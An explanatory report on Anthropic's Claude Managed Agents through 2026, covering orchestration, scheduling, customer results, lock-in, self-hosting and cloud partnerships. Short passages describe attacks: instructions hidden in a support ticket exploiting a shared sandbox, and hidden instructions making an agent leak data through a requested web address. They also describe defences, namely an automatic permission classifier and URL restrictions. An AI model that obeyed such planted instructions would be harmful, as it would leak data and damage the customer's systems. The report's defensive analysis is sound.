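Anthropic opened multi-agent orchestration to all developers on the same day as outcomes. A coordinator agent divides a job among specialist agents, each with its own model, instructions, tools and context window. The Decoder reports a limit of 20 different agents and 25 parallel lines of work, called threads. The specialists cannot delegate further.

If the shop's checkout page started failing for everyone, a coordinator could have one specialist read the recent code changes, another the error logs and a third the support tickets. The three specialists would finish sooner than a single agent, and the coordinator's context window would receive their findings rather than everything they had read.

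Dividing a job among several agents can also save tokens. Four agents taking five steps each would process 180,000 input tokens in total, plus the coordinator's, compared with 480,000 for the twenty-step repair. This works only when the parts are independent, and the steps of that repair are not. Specialists that each have to read the same background files can also easily cancel the saving.

An attacker might hide instructions in a support ticket, so the shop can leave GitHub out of the tools it gives the agent that reads tickets. This protection is incomplete because the specialists share one sandbox, where the ticket-reading agent can still edit files that the patch-writing agent uses.

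Since 7 August, an agent has also been able to consult an "advisor" in the middle of a task. The advisor is a model at least as capable as the agent's own. Since 9 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, an agent has been able to write a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results. Anthropic suggests this for jobs such as reviewing hundreds of documents.

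### Running without anyone to start it or approve it

Until June, customers who wanted an agent to run every night needed their own program to start each session. On 9 June, Anthropic added scheduled deployments, which start a new session at set times. Anthropic's announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, lists a nightly data transfer and a weekly compliance check among the suggested uses. Because each run is a new session, an agent needs a memory store or some other record to compare this week's results with last week's.

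The same release let vaults supply keys to ordinary command-line programs, using the placeholders described earlier. Two of those programs, from Browserbase and Kernel, also let the agents operate a web browser for the first time. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) calls scheduling and credentials the kind of infrastructure work that has kept many enterprise projects in the pilot stage. Its only evidence is the customers in Anthropic's announcement.

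Individual developers already had a similar feature in Claude Code routines, which Anthropic released as a research preview on 14 April. Routines run in Claude Code's cloud rather than on the Claude Platform. The technology site Inventive HQ, which compares the two, argues that scheduled agents make very small automations worthwhile because a prompt and a schedule take about five minutes to set up. Nobody would build a dedicated system just to list the security certificates that expire this month. A developer at the shop could use a routine for her own chores, while the company would use a scheduled deployment for a job that its customers depend on.

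Approvals could still hold up an overnight run. On 10 September, Anthropic added an automatic setting under which the service evaluates each tool call and either runs it, refuses it or pauses for a person to decide. This could save the shop's repairs a six-hour wait, but the shop has to trust Anthropic's system to detect risky actions. The event stream records how the system evaluated each call, so the shop can check its decisions afterwards.

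Anthropic tightened other controls as agents ran with less supervision. It added spending caps for sessions on 7 August. In October it restricted the tool that opens web pages, because hidden instructions could make an agent send out data by requesting a web address containing that data. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message or in search results. Addresses that the model made up or got from a command it ran do not count. Commands in the sandbox follow separate network settings, which customers still have to restrict.

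### What was still unfinished in December

The whole service was still in beta in late November, according to Anthropic, although every Claude Platform customer could use it. Two features, dreaming and MCP tunnels, were in a more limited research preview, which customers had to ask to join. MCP tunnels are a way to reach MCP servers on a company's private network. Anthropic warns that it may change both features in ways that break customers' programs, with as little as one week's notice.

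| Feature | Date added | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 23 April | Beta |
| Outcomes | 6 May (on request from 8 April) | Beta |
| Multi-agent orchestration | 6 May (on request from 8 April) | Beta |
| Dreaming | 6 May | Research preview |
| Scheduled deployments | 9 June | Beta |
| Vault keys for command-line programs | 9 June | Beta |
| Automatic permission decisions | 10 September | Beta |
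| Agents that write workflows for other agents | 9 October | Beta |

Outcomes and orchestration moved from research preview to beta in four weeks, while dreaming had spent seven months in preview. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta of a newer, self-hosted version of the service on 12 November, and Anthropic's *Articles* lists a public preview of another new version, on Amazon Bedrock, from 2 December.

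### The customers at launch

Anthropic introduced the service in April under the heading "get to production 10x faster" and wrote that teams were already shipping at that speed. It named five customers in the text of the launch post and quoted several more, including Atlassian. The table's information on Rakuten's earlier arrangement comes from a later interview, Anthropic's *Q&A*, and the rest comes from the launch post.

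| Customer | The agent's work | Earlier arrangement | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notion | Writes code, websites and presentations inside a Notion workspace | Not given | No figure; still in a private test |
| Rakuten | Makes spreadsheets, slides and apps for staff who ask in Slack or Teams | Agent infrastructure that Rakuten built itself | Each specialist agent deployed within a week |
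| Asana | Takes on tasks and drafts documents in Asana projects | Not given | Advanced features added "dramatically faster" |
| Sentry | Writes patches for errors that Seer has traced | Seer found the cause and developers wrote the fix | First version in weeks instead of months |
| Vibecode | Turns users' descriptions into working apps | Users set up sandboxes and tools by hand, over weeks or months | Set-up at least 10 times quicker |
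| Atlassian | Does developers' tasks assigned in Jira, its project tracker | Not given | Agents built in weeks instead of months |

Two other customers gave figures in the launch post. One, whose agent uses users' documents and correspondence to answer questions, said the service had cut development time tenfold. The other built an agent that researches the people its users are about to meet, and said the work went three times as fast.

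The week Rakuten reports for a new agent is hard to interpret. The company had already invested heavily in its own infrastructure before it switched, so its engineers knew how to build agents and which jobs to give them. A company starting from nothing might need longer. Rakuten also didn't report how long a new agent took on its old system.

### Later accounts

From April, customers began to report how well their agents worked, not just how fast they had built them. Rakuten said memory had reduced first-pass errors by 97%, with 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. Anthropic did not publish the number of errors before or after. If an agent kept making the same mistake in a weekly report, for example, a single good note in its memory could account for most of such an improvement.

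Wisedocs, which uses agents to check documents, reported a 30% gain in speed from the memory feature and later said reviews ran 50% faster with the outcomes feature. Netflix used several agents in parallel to search the logs of hundreds of software builds for recurring problems, but gave no figure for the results.

The most striking result came from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. With dreaming, its agents remembered how to get around problems with particular file types, and completion rates in Harvey's tests rose about sixfold. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the earlier rate was at most about 17%. This suggests that either the tests concentrated on difficult cases or a few technical obstacles had been blocking most of the work. Other customers are unlikely to have so much room for improvement.

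In June, Actively AI, which makes sales software, said it had replaced its own scheduler with Anthropic's. Notion used the new vault keys to let agents upload files through its command-line program, and said this met its security team's rules because the agents never received the keys. These accounts include no measurements either, but they describe specific infrastructure that customers no longer have to build or maintain, which is what Anthropic had promised.

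After ABC Legal, an American company that delivers legal documents, gave Claude to its 1,100 employees, teams across the company started building automations without being asked. Anthropic's *How ABC Legal turned every employee into a builder* (2026) presents the service as a way to turn these scattered experiments into a set of agents that the company could govern. The benefit here is control, and building faster might even have made the automations harder to govern.

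Asana's later account also shows how much an agent can depend on earlier preparation. In Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (September 2026), Asana's chief product officer, Arnab Bose, describes agents with roles such as campaign analyst or content writer, each with the access its role requires. They use a map of the company's tasks, owners and deadlines that Asana had developed years before it had agents. Asana had therefore largely solved the problem of scattered information, which renting a harness would not have solved.

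### Every gives up its own machines

Every, a media company that also makes software, published its own account in *Inside Anthropic’s 2026 Developer Conference* (2026). Marcus Moretti, who runs Every's writing tool Spiral, reports that the team set up an agent in an afternoon and that it was answering requests from other companies' programs the next day. The agent's coordinator, a small Claude model, asks the user questions and then has larger models write the drafts. A grader compares each draft with Every's editorial principles and the user's style.

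This is the fastest deployment in any of the accounts, and the account of it did not come through Anthropic's marketing. But Spiral was an existing product, and Every had already worked out what good writing meant for it. In the same article, Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, called the features announced in May "nice but not groundbreaking". He thought it mattered more that a model company now supplied the harness and the computer as well as the model.

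By October, Every had moved a larger system to the service. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Every's article, explains that the company had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to run dozens of agents on rented virtual machines. Staff had to watch the agents constantly, restart them after crashes and sign them in again when access tokens expired. Every replaced them with one shared agent in Slack that runs on Claude Managed Agents.

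The summary gives no figure for the time saved. When Every moved from rented machines to the service, it also replaced dozens of personal agents with a single shared one, which would have been easier to look after on rented machines too. Still, a replaceable harness and a vault directly address crashes and expired sign-ins, and Every extended its use of the service after five months, which is better evidence than a quotation collected for a launch.

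### Anthropic's own sales team

The most detailed account is about Anthropic itself. In September, Anthropic published an article by Carl Johnson, who leads part of its sales team, about an agent that helps companies buy Claude. Previously, a buyer filled in a form, a junior salesperson assessed the request, and an account executive took over if it looked promising. Tens of thousands of requests arrived each month, and some people waited several days for an answer to a simple pricing question.

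One engineer built the first version of the agent in a few weeks. It now holds thousands of conversations a day and can take a buyer through to payment. It passes larger or more complicated deals to a salesperson, along with the conversation. According to Johnson, the people it refers to sales become "opportunities", or serious sales prospects, more than twice as often as people who used the old form, and their deals close about five days sooner.

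The two groups differ, however. The old form included everyone, while the agent answers simple questions itself and passes on only the remaining people. Suppose 1,000 people used to fill in the form and 100 became opportunities, a rate of 10%. If the agent answers 600 of them and passes on the other 400, including the same 100 prospects, the rate rises to 25% with no additional opportunities. Buyers can also choose between the agent and a salesperson, so those who choose the agent may already have been more likely to buy. The doubled rate is therefore not evidence that the agent is better at selling, though the shorter wait does benefit customers.

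The account gives more useful detail about the work itself. Because the service ran the loop, the sessions and the hosting, Johnson's colleagues spent their time on the instructions, the tools and the knowledge base. Sales staff edited the instructions directly in Anthropic's console. The team had reached its seventh version after about a week of internal testing and was still changing the instructions every week after release. A hosted platform leaves this work to the customer, and it took weeks even at Anthropic, which makes the platform.

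### How much faster is it?

The customers' figures do not support "10x faster" as a general claim. Of the eight accounts in the launch post, two mention a factor of ten. Vibecode's figure applies only to setting up an agent's infrastructure, one part of building it, so just one customer reported a tenfold cut in development time. Another customer reported a factor of three. For Sentry or Atlassian to have worked ten times as fast, a project that now took three weeks would previously have had to take about seven months. Rakuten, Notion and Asana gave no baseline for comparison.

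The time the service can save is also limited by how much of a project is infrastructure work. A Substack post, also titled *Managed Agents*, by a developer who builds agents at work, estimates that sandboxes, authentication, error recovery and similar tasks take 70% of the time. Eliminating all of that work would make the project go 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold gain is possible only if infrastructure takes at least 90% of the time. That may be true of a simple agent with a lot of infrastructure around it, but the 70% is only one developer's estimate. Trilogy AI agrees that the service replaces months of work, though it has no measurements of its own.

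A saving of weeks or a few months is easier to believe, because several customers report it independently and it fits the developer's estimate and the kind of work the service takes over. A team that already has a working harness and spare machines would save much less.

Anthropic published nearly all these accounts, and it chose the customers and had no reason to include failed projects. Its announcements from April to June give no figures for outages, failed sessions or customers who stopped using the service. Some of the named customers did stay long enough to adopt later features, including Rakuten and Notion, which appear both at launch and in June.

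To test build time independently, two similar teams would have to build the same agent, one on Claude Managed Agents and the other on its own infrastructure, and record their hours, including time spent on tests and corrections after release. TrueFoundry compared the service with its own harness, but it measured the scores and costs of finished systems, not how long they took to build.

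## April to November 2026: dependence on one supplier, rival developer tools and the self-hosted version

A company that rents Claude Managed Agents depends on Anthropic for its session history and credentials as well as the model. In April VentureBeat warned that this could lead to lock-in, where changing supplier becomes expensive because a company's data, settings and habits depend on the current one. Between May and November Anthropic let customers run more of the service themselves, until only the model had to run elsewhere.

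### What the critics object to

VentureBeat's main objection was that Anthropic keeps the session data in a database it manages. The article also warned that customers would be subject to Anthropic's terms and any changes to its platform, and that agents might get conflicting instructions from "two control planes", one in the customer's own orchestration system and the other in Anthropic's. In May VentureBeat wrote that Claude's next competition for business customers would be over the control plane rather than models.

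PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New Agents Product Pressures a Crowded Startup Category* argues that Anthropic becomes hard to replace when it runs a customer's agents, rather than only selling access to a model, because the customer builds its daily work around those agents.

These objections concern who holds the data, who controls the agent and how hard it is to leave. Only the last is strictly lock-in. A customer that could leave easily might still dislike having its logs on Anthropic's machines.

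The worry about conflicting instructions is the weakest of the objections, because customers can control an agent through tool, approval and network settings, which the service enforces regardless of what the model has read. VentureBeat thought the problem would be most serious if customers could control an agent only by giving it more text to read. The worry about platform changes is better founded, since customers cannot keep the harness at a chosen version.

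### What a customer can take with it

Suppose the shop has used the service for a year and wants to move its repair agent to another supplier.

| What the shop has built up | Can it get a copy? | What moving it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definition | Yes, as a text file | Replace the built-in tools and retest the instructions |
| Session logs | Yes, in full | Convert the format; unfinished sessions cannot simply continue elsewhere |
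| Memory | Yes, as text files | Copy the files |
| Grading criteria | Yes, the shop wrote them | Find another grader and check that its scores are similar |
| Credentials | No | Enter or issue them again |

The agent definition is short. An example from Anthropic takes a few lines to name the model and the set of built-in tools and give the instructions in plain English. The shop can keep this file with the rest of its code. The shop's MCP connections should work with any other supplier that supports the standard. The instructions are harder to move to another supplier than they look, because the shop has probably spent months adjusting them to how Claude and Anthropic's harness behave.

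Anthropic says customers can also fetch a session's complete event history. A copy is enough for an auditor, but another platform would need special software to resume a session from it. The shop can avoid the problem by letting tonight's repairs finish and starting tomorrow's on the new platform, but this would be harder for a company whose sessions last for weeks.

VentureBeat's point about the database therefore better supports the objection that Anthropic holds the data than the objection that the service is hard to leave. If the service is down or Anthropic closes the shop's account, the shop can read only the logs it has already copied.

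Memory is the easiest item to move. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* gives a limit of 2,000 files per store and 100 kB per file, so a full store holds only about 200 MB of text. The note about gift messages sharing a function with discount codes is just as useful with another company's model.

The grading criteria are also only text, but the new supplier's grader may apply them differently. For example, one grader might reject a patch that corrects a spelling mistake in a neighbouring function, while another accepts it. The shop would have to compare the two graders on some old repairs before trusting the new scores.

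Credentials are the only item a customer cannot retrieve from the service. The customer can replace a password or token in a vault, but Anthropic never returns the stored value. This is a minor nuisance for the shop, which can create a new GitHub token in a few minutes. It could be a serious problem for a software company whose 5,000 users have each connected their own Slack account, because the company might have to ask all of them to sign in again, and some would not bother. The company could have kept its own copies of the tokens, but they might no longer work, because the vault renews tokens when they expire. Keeping copies outside the vault would also defeat much of its purpose.

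This restriction is good security practice, even if it makes leaving harder, because a vault that returned its secrets would be a better target for thieves. OpenAI's vaults don't return secrets either.

The best reply to the lock-in criticism is that customers who leave can take nearly everything they have stored with them. A company that builds its own harness can also get locked in, if only a few of its engineers understand the software. VentureBeat itself accepts that the service helps companies that find it too complicated to put agents into production.

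However, the exported files don't include the harness. An agent with the same instructions may do worse without it, and the shop will find out only by testing. In the October survey described earlier, most companies that had changed only the model needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering. A customer leaving Claude Managed Agents has to change the model and the harness at once. The customer's best protection is to keep its own good set of tests, which will also show whether the replacement works.

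### Makers of orchestration tools

PYMNTS reports that most companies had not built their own infrastructure for agents and had turned to start-ups selling frameworks, workflow software and management tools. Anthropic now bundles many of the same functions. If PYMNTS is right, the service mainly takes business from those start-ups. But most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their own harness, so Anthropic may be competing at least as much with its customers' engineers.

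Start-ups working on agents raised $2.8 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS. Sycamore raised $65 million the week before Anthropic's launch to build an orchestration system for large companies. Sierra raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion in September 2025, but it is a less direct competitor because it sells finished customer-service agents. All these deals came before the launch, so they aren't evidence of how investors reacted to it.

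PYMNTS compares the start-ups with companies that once sold database management, deployment and monitoring tools for the cloud. The cloud companies gradually added those functions to their own platforms, so the independent makers had to offer something different or become part of a platform.

Some tool makers have responded with features Anthropic does not offer. Omnara describes its product as an open-source, self-hostable alternative to Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API. TrueFoundry's open-source harness also runs models from other companies. Such tools address the lock-in criticism more directly than an export function can, because they let customers change models without changing platforms. Customers still have to retest their agents with each new model, and those who host the software themselves also have to keep it running.

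### Partners as well as competitors

Anthropic's runtime fee includes a container, so at launch the service competed with companies that rent out sandboxes. In May Anthropic began letting customers use those companies' sandboxes with its harness, initially naming Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as supported providers. By late November, Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* listed guides from 11 providers, including products from Amazon and Google.

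The providers can sell more than a bare container this way. Cloudflare offers browser access, email and control over outgoing traffic, according to its *Set up Claude Managed Agents*, while Anthropic still runs the agent loop. Vercel's firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox, much as Anthropic's proxy does. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, tested the arrangement with OpenShell, a project that Nvidia started. If Claude Managed Agents succeeds, it can bring customers to all these companies, although those customers will probably have less need for any harness the companies sell.

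Arcade, which sells software that connects agents to business applications, also calls its product complementary. It argues that Anthropic built infrastructure for the agent's "brain" but left customers to work out how the agent acts for thousands of people, each with their own permissions. Arcade overstates this gap when it writes that Anthropic had no general solution for credentials, because vaults can hold separate tokens for each user and the service can renew them.

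Some work remains for Arcade. Anthropic's customers have to obtain each user's token before they can store it in a vault, and someone has to decide which agents may use which tools. Arcade also adapts its tools to language models, for instance by returning an error message that the model can act on instead of an unexplained code.

Makers of evaluation and monitoring tools are in a similar position. Anthropic's console shows every step of a session, and its outcomes feature grades the result, so some customers may not need LangChain or another supplier for those jobs. But *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers can export the session log through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. The shop could therefore keep using its website's monitoring system. Independent testing tools also have an advantage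 when a customer wants to compare Claude with another company's model, because Anthropic's service does not run other companies' models.

### Customers that sell agents themselves

Several of Anthropic's customers, including Notion, Asana, Atlassian and Sentry, use the service to build agents that they sell as part of their own products. In May Anthropic also cited Clay, whose agent Sculptor builds and tests sales workflows, and Rogo, which was building an analyst agent for bankers and investors.

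Anthropic also sells its own agents. Claude Code fixes bugs, like Sentry's agent, and Claude Cowork handles office work, like the agents in Notion and Asana. Anthropic's website advertises Claude for legal and financial work, where Harvey and Rogo operate. These companies are buying infrastructure from a possible competitor that sets the price they pay for it.

Rogo says it accepts this because it can concentrate on its financial tools and data and on a product that suits the way investors work. That makes sense if bankers choose Rogo for those things. A company whose product is little more than Claude with a good set of instructions is less protected, because Anthropic can offer something similar without paying list price for the tokens. Such a company would face the same danger if it built its own harness, because it would still rely on Claude.

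### The purchase of Stainless

On 18 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had acquired Stainless, a company whose software generates SDKs from a formal description of an API. These SDKs are libraries that let developers call the API from their own programming language without writing each request by hand. Unlike the Claude Agent SDK, they contain no harness. Because the libraries all come from the same description, a new feature can appear in every language at about the same time. Stainless can also generate MCP servers from that description, so that agents can use the API too.

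Anthropic was already a customer of Stainless, which generated its official SDKs. Anthropic's documentation for memory stores shows how to make the same request in seven programming languages and with a command-line tool. Updating all of these by hand would take a lot of repetitive work, because Claude Managed Agents adds features every few weeks.

The purchase probably did little to lock in Anthropic's customers, who already used the same libraries. It mattered more to other companies that relied on Stainless, including OpenAI, because part of their developer tools would depend on a competitor if they stayed.

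### From May: the customer's own sandbox

Anthropic released self-hosted sandboxes in public beta on 19 May at a developer conference in London. It didn't have to redesign the service to do this because it had already separated the harness from the sandbox.

To use one, the shop runs a program called a worker on its own machine. When a crash report starts a session, Anthropic queues the session, and the worker claims it and downloads the agent's memory files. The model, still running on Anthropic's side, sends a request to read the checkout file, and the worker reads the file and sends back its text. The worker makes all the connections from inside the shop's network, so the shop doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. If the worker is switched off, the session waits in the queue.

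With the self-hosted version, complete files stay within the customer's security perimeter, but the model has to receive the text it works on, and Anthropic stores that text in the session log. If the agent opens a file of customer addresses, the addresses go to Anthropic. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic Brings AI Agent Execution Into Enterprise Walls* overstates the protection when it claims that sensitive data stays entirely within the perimeter.

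Customers also lose some conveniences. The service doesn't copy GitHub repositories into a self-hosted sandbox, so they have to do that themselves. To keep ordinary passwords out of the sandbox, they have to run their own proxy or use a provider that supplies one, but credentials for MCP servers can remain in Anthropic's vault.

Companies that already had suitable machines seem to have managed this quickly. According to Anthropic's announcement, a customer using Cloudflare had a first useful version of its agent in two days, and one using Modal had a working version in under a week. Neither customer gives a baseline or says how long it took to make the agent reliable.

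### From November: the harness, credentials and log

On 12 November, Anthropic opened a private beta in which customers run every part of the service except the model. Anthropic explained that agents were taking on more critical work without supervision, and that some teams wanted everything in their own environment. Until then, those teams had to build the platform themselves.

In the self-hosted version, the customer runs a server, a PostgreSQL database for the session history and the workers where the agent uses its tools. The customer can keep credentials in its own secrets manager. *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing the documentation, that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

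| | Anthropic hosts everything | Customer hosts the sandbox | Customer hosts the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available from | 8 April | 19 May | 12 November |
| Harness | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Sandbox | Anthropic | Customer or its chosen provider | Customer |
| Session log | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Credentials | Anthropic's vault | Anthropic's vault for MCP; customer's proxy for other keys | Customer |
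| Models | Claude | Claude | Claude |
| Zero data retention | Not available | Not available | Applies to model requests if the customer has an agreement |
| Runtime fee | $0.08 per session-hour | Reportedly the same | Not published |
| Status in late November | Beta | Beta | Private beta |

Zero data retention becomes possible because the customer, rather than Anthropic, now stores the session history. Anthropic treats each request to Claude like any other API call. The documentation makes no similar exception for HIPAA, so American healthcare companies may still be unable to use the service with patient data.

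The customer also takes on much of the work that Anthropic offered to handle in April. It has to secure the server, install updates, back up the database and decide when to delete old sessions. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, points out that the server never deletes sessions based on age. If the customer doesn't set a deletion policy, the text of every file the agent has read will stay in the database.

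Some features are also missing. Cornelißen's list includes scheduled deployments, the ready-made skills for Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files, and parts of multi-agent orchestration. Without scheduled deployments, a shop that wanted to check its whole website every week would need its own program to start the check.

Customers may also have to act within eight hours if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, according to a report by the technology site The New Stack that Owen (2026) relays in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*. A small company with nobody on call at night could struggle to meet that deadline.

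The move from Anthropic's hosted version to its self-hosted one also indicates how portable the agents are. Both versions have the same core API, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents, according to Vonk. But Cornelißen found that customers can't transfer existing agents or sessions and have to recreate everything on the new server. For the shop, with one agent in a text file, this might take an afternoon. A company with hundreds of agents and thousands of stored credentials would need a migration project, even if it stayed with Anthropic.

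The private beta also bears on whether infrastructure was holding businesses back. Its intended customers are able and willing to run servers, databases and containers, but would otherwise lack the software that turns these into a platform for agents. In April, Anthropic treated running the infrastructure and having this software as a single problem, but a company can need the software without wanting anyone else to host it.

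### Where the model requests go

The customer can send the harness's model requests to Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry or its own gateway. A gateway is a program that relays a company's model requests and lets the company record them or limit spending.

The choice of cloud platform affects who sees a customer's data. A customer that uses Amazon Bedrock can now run the service in its own Amazon account and keep its data away from Anthropic. Microsoft Foundry doesn't offer this separation, because Anthropic operates Claude there.

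Requests sent directly to Anthropic also carry identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment. Vonk reports that these contain no names or text, but customers can't turn them off, and they let Anthropic see how much each agent is used. If a safety filter blocks one of these direct requests, another Claude model, possibly a less capable one, may answer instead. The substitution appears only in the session's history. Customers can turn substitution off, which would be sensible for anyone investigating why an agent's performance dropped.

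Accounts differ on whether customers can use models other than Claude with the November version. According to the summary and comparison table in Cornelißen's article, customers can choose the model and provider themselves. Vonk writes that the model still comes from one vendor, whichever cloud customers use to access it.

The documentation supports Vonk. Anthropic's *Create Agent* names only versions of Claude when describing the setting that selects an agent's model. The self-hosted version has the same core API, and Anthropic's announcement describes the new choice as where to send "requests to Claude". Customers can therefore choose which company supplies Claude and which version to use, but they can't choose GPT or Gemini.

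An engineer could try to get around this by programming the gateway to pass a request meant for Claude to another model and translate the reply. But Vonk describes the gateway as standing in front of one of the Claude providers. A customer that tried this would have to maintain the translation itself and could not expect the harness, which Anthropic designed for Claude, to suit the other model.

### What remains of the lock-in, and what it costs

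The November version fully resolves VentureBeat's objection about the database, since customers now own the database and would keep their session history if Anthropic closed their accounts. It also resolves part of the objection about control. Customers install the updates themselves, so they can presumably test a new harness before deploying it, unless a safety deadline forces them to hurry.

The difficulty of leaving changes less. The agents still run only on Claude, and their instructions still suit Anthropic's harness. Credentials are easier to move if the company keeps them in its own secrets manager. But the company also has servers, procedures and staff devoted to Anthropic's software, which could make it more reluctant to switch. Vonk calls this "a different lock-in than before", which seems right.

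Customers that host only the sandbox apparently still pay the runtime fee. The evidence is thin, a report on the personal website mythos.one that Anthropic's pricing did not change, but the claim is plausible because Anthropic still runs the harness and stores the log. The shop would then pay its usual $4,400 a year in runtime fees, plus about $2,700 for containers if they cost $0.05 an hour elsewhere. It would pay twice for the sandbox, though the extra cost is small compared with its token bill.

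Cornelißen found no price or licence fee for the November version in the announcement or the documentation's overview pages. If Anthropic charges nothing for the software, it gives up the shop's runtime fees but keeps the much larger token sales, or shares them with a cloud company if the shop buys Claude through one.

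## April to November 2026: Anthropic and the cloud companies as partners and competitors

Customers who run the self-hosted version can get Claude from Anthropic or from a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft probably earn money either way, because Anthropic rents computing power from all three. They also hold shares in Anthropic, resell Claude and sell their own agent platforms. Anthropic writes in its final prospectus that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

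Anthropic revised several of the amounts before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The minimum spending in the table comes from the amended filing of 2 November, which Sean (2026) summarises in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The stakes come from the final prospectus.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending as first announced | Over $100 billion in ten years | No amount given | $30 billion |
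| Minimum spending in the November filing | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| Average per year | $11.0 billion | $16.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Stake at the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% | Much smaller investment (see below) |
| Claude sold through | Amazon Bedrock; Claude Platform on AWS | Google Cloud, in two versions | Microsoft Foundry |
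| Own agent platform | Bedrock AgentCore | Agent Platform | Foundry Agent Service |

Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If it used only $80 billion of Amazon's computing power over the ten years, it would still have to pay the other $30 billion, subject to some adjustments. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it. The Microsoft agreement also lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

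### Amazon

Anthropic and Amazon announced their agreement on 20 April 2026, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services. In return, Amazon invested another $5 billion and committed up to $20 billion more, Nolan (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. The agreement covers up to five gigawatts of capacity, about sixteen times that of the Colossus 1 data centre.

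Amazon's later investment becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for taking more of Amazon's computing capacity. Some of the money is likely to return to Amazon as payment for that capacity.

By the time of the listing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and its stake was worth about $161 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. Amazon and Google both hold nonvoting Class N stock, which Anthropic created mainly for "strategic business partners". If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert to ordinary voting stock.

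Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares, but it agreed to convert only while it owns 12% or less. Its current 14.6% is above that limit, so the limit presumably applies to a different measure of the stake. For example, Amazon owns only about 11% of Anthropic if the total includes shares that people have a right to but do not yet hold. Anthropic's fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion implies 18 billion shares on that basis, of which Amazon has 1.94 billion.

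Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that it couldn't convert because of the cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon can deduct the debt from certain payments it owes Anthropic, Zinner reports.

Amazon has reasons to want Anthropic to do well. Anthropic's $110 billion is about 19% of the spending AWS customers had contracted for by the end of September. Rijo also reports that, in a single quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than it earned from advertising. But Amazon also sells its own Nova models and AgentCore, a platform for hosting agents.

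### Google and Broadcom

In its 6 April announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it would get "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027, but gave no exact amount or price. A later funding statement, which the Singaporean investment fund GIC published, puts the amount at five gigawatts.

The filings show that Anthropic gets Google's chips under several agreements. In March 2026 it signed a contract for hosting on Google's cloud, which the two companies kept amending until October. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) describes a draft with a minimum commitment of $111.1 billion. The minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in November. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and others for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates that this will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, in addition to the $121.3 billion.

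Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also lends it the rent. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. Instead of paying in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent this way for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

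Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the listing and bought about $10 billion of shares at the offering price. Its stake was then worth about $147 billion.

Accounts of Google's remaining commitment differ. Nolan reported in June that Google had committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion depending on milestones. Zinner, citing the October filing, puts the later part at up to $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. The $10 billion difference matches the size of Google's option to buy shares at the listing, so Nolan and Zinner may be counting the option differently. If Google used that option for its November purchase, the remaining financing may have fallen to about $10 billion.

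Google can hold back some of this financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded. Google also competes with Anthropic by selling its own Gemini models to many of the same businesses.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's agreement is older. On 18 November 2025, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power on Azure. By November 2026, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitment had grown to $44.9 billion. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, $5 billion would have bought about 1.3% of the company. Microsoft also took part in the private share sale that accompanied the listing.

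Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the processors it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. Anthropic has the right to cancel undelivered capacity without paying for it, but it would still need to find that capacity elsewhere.

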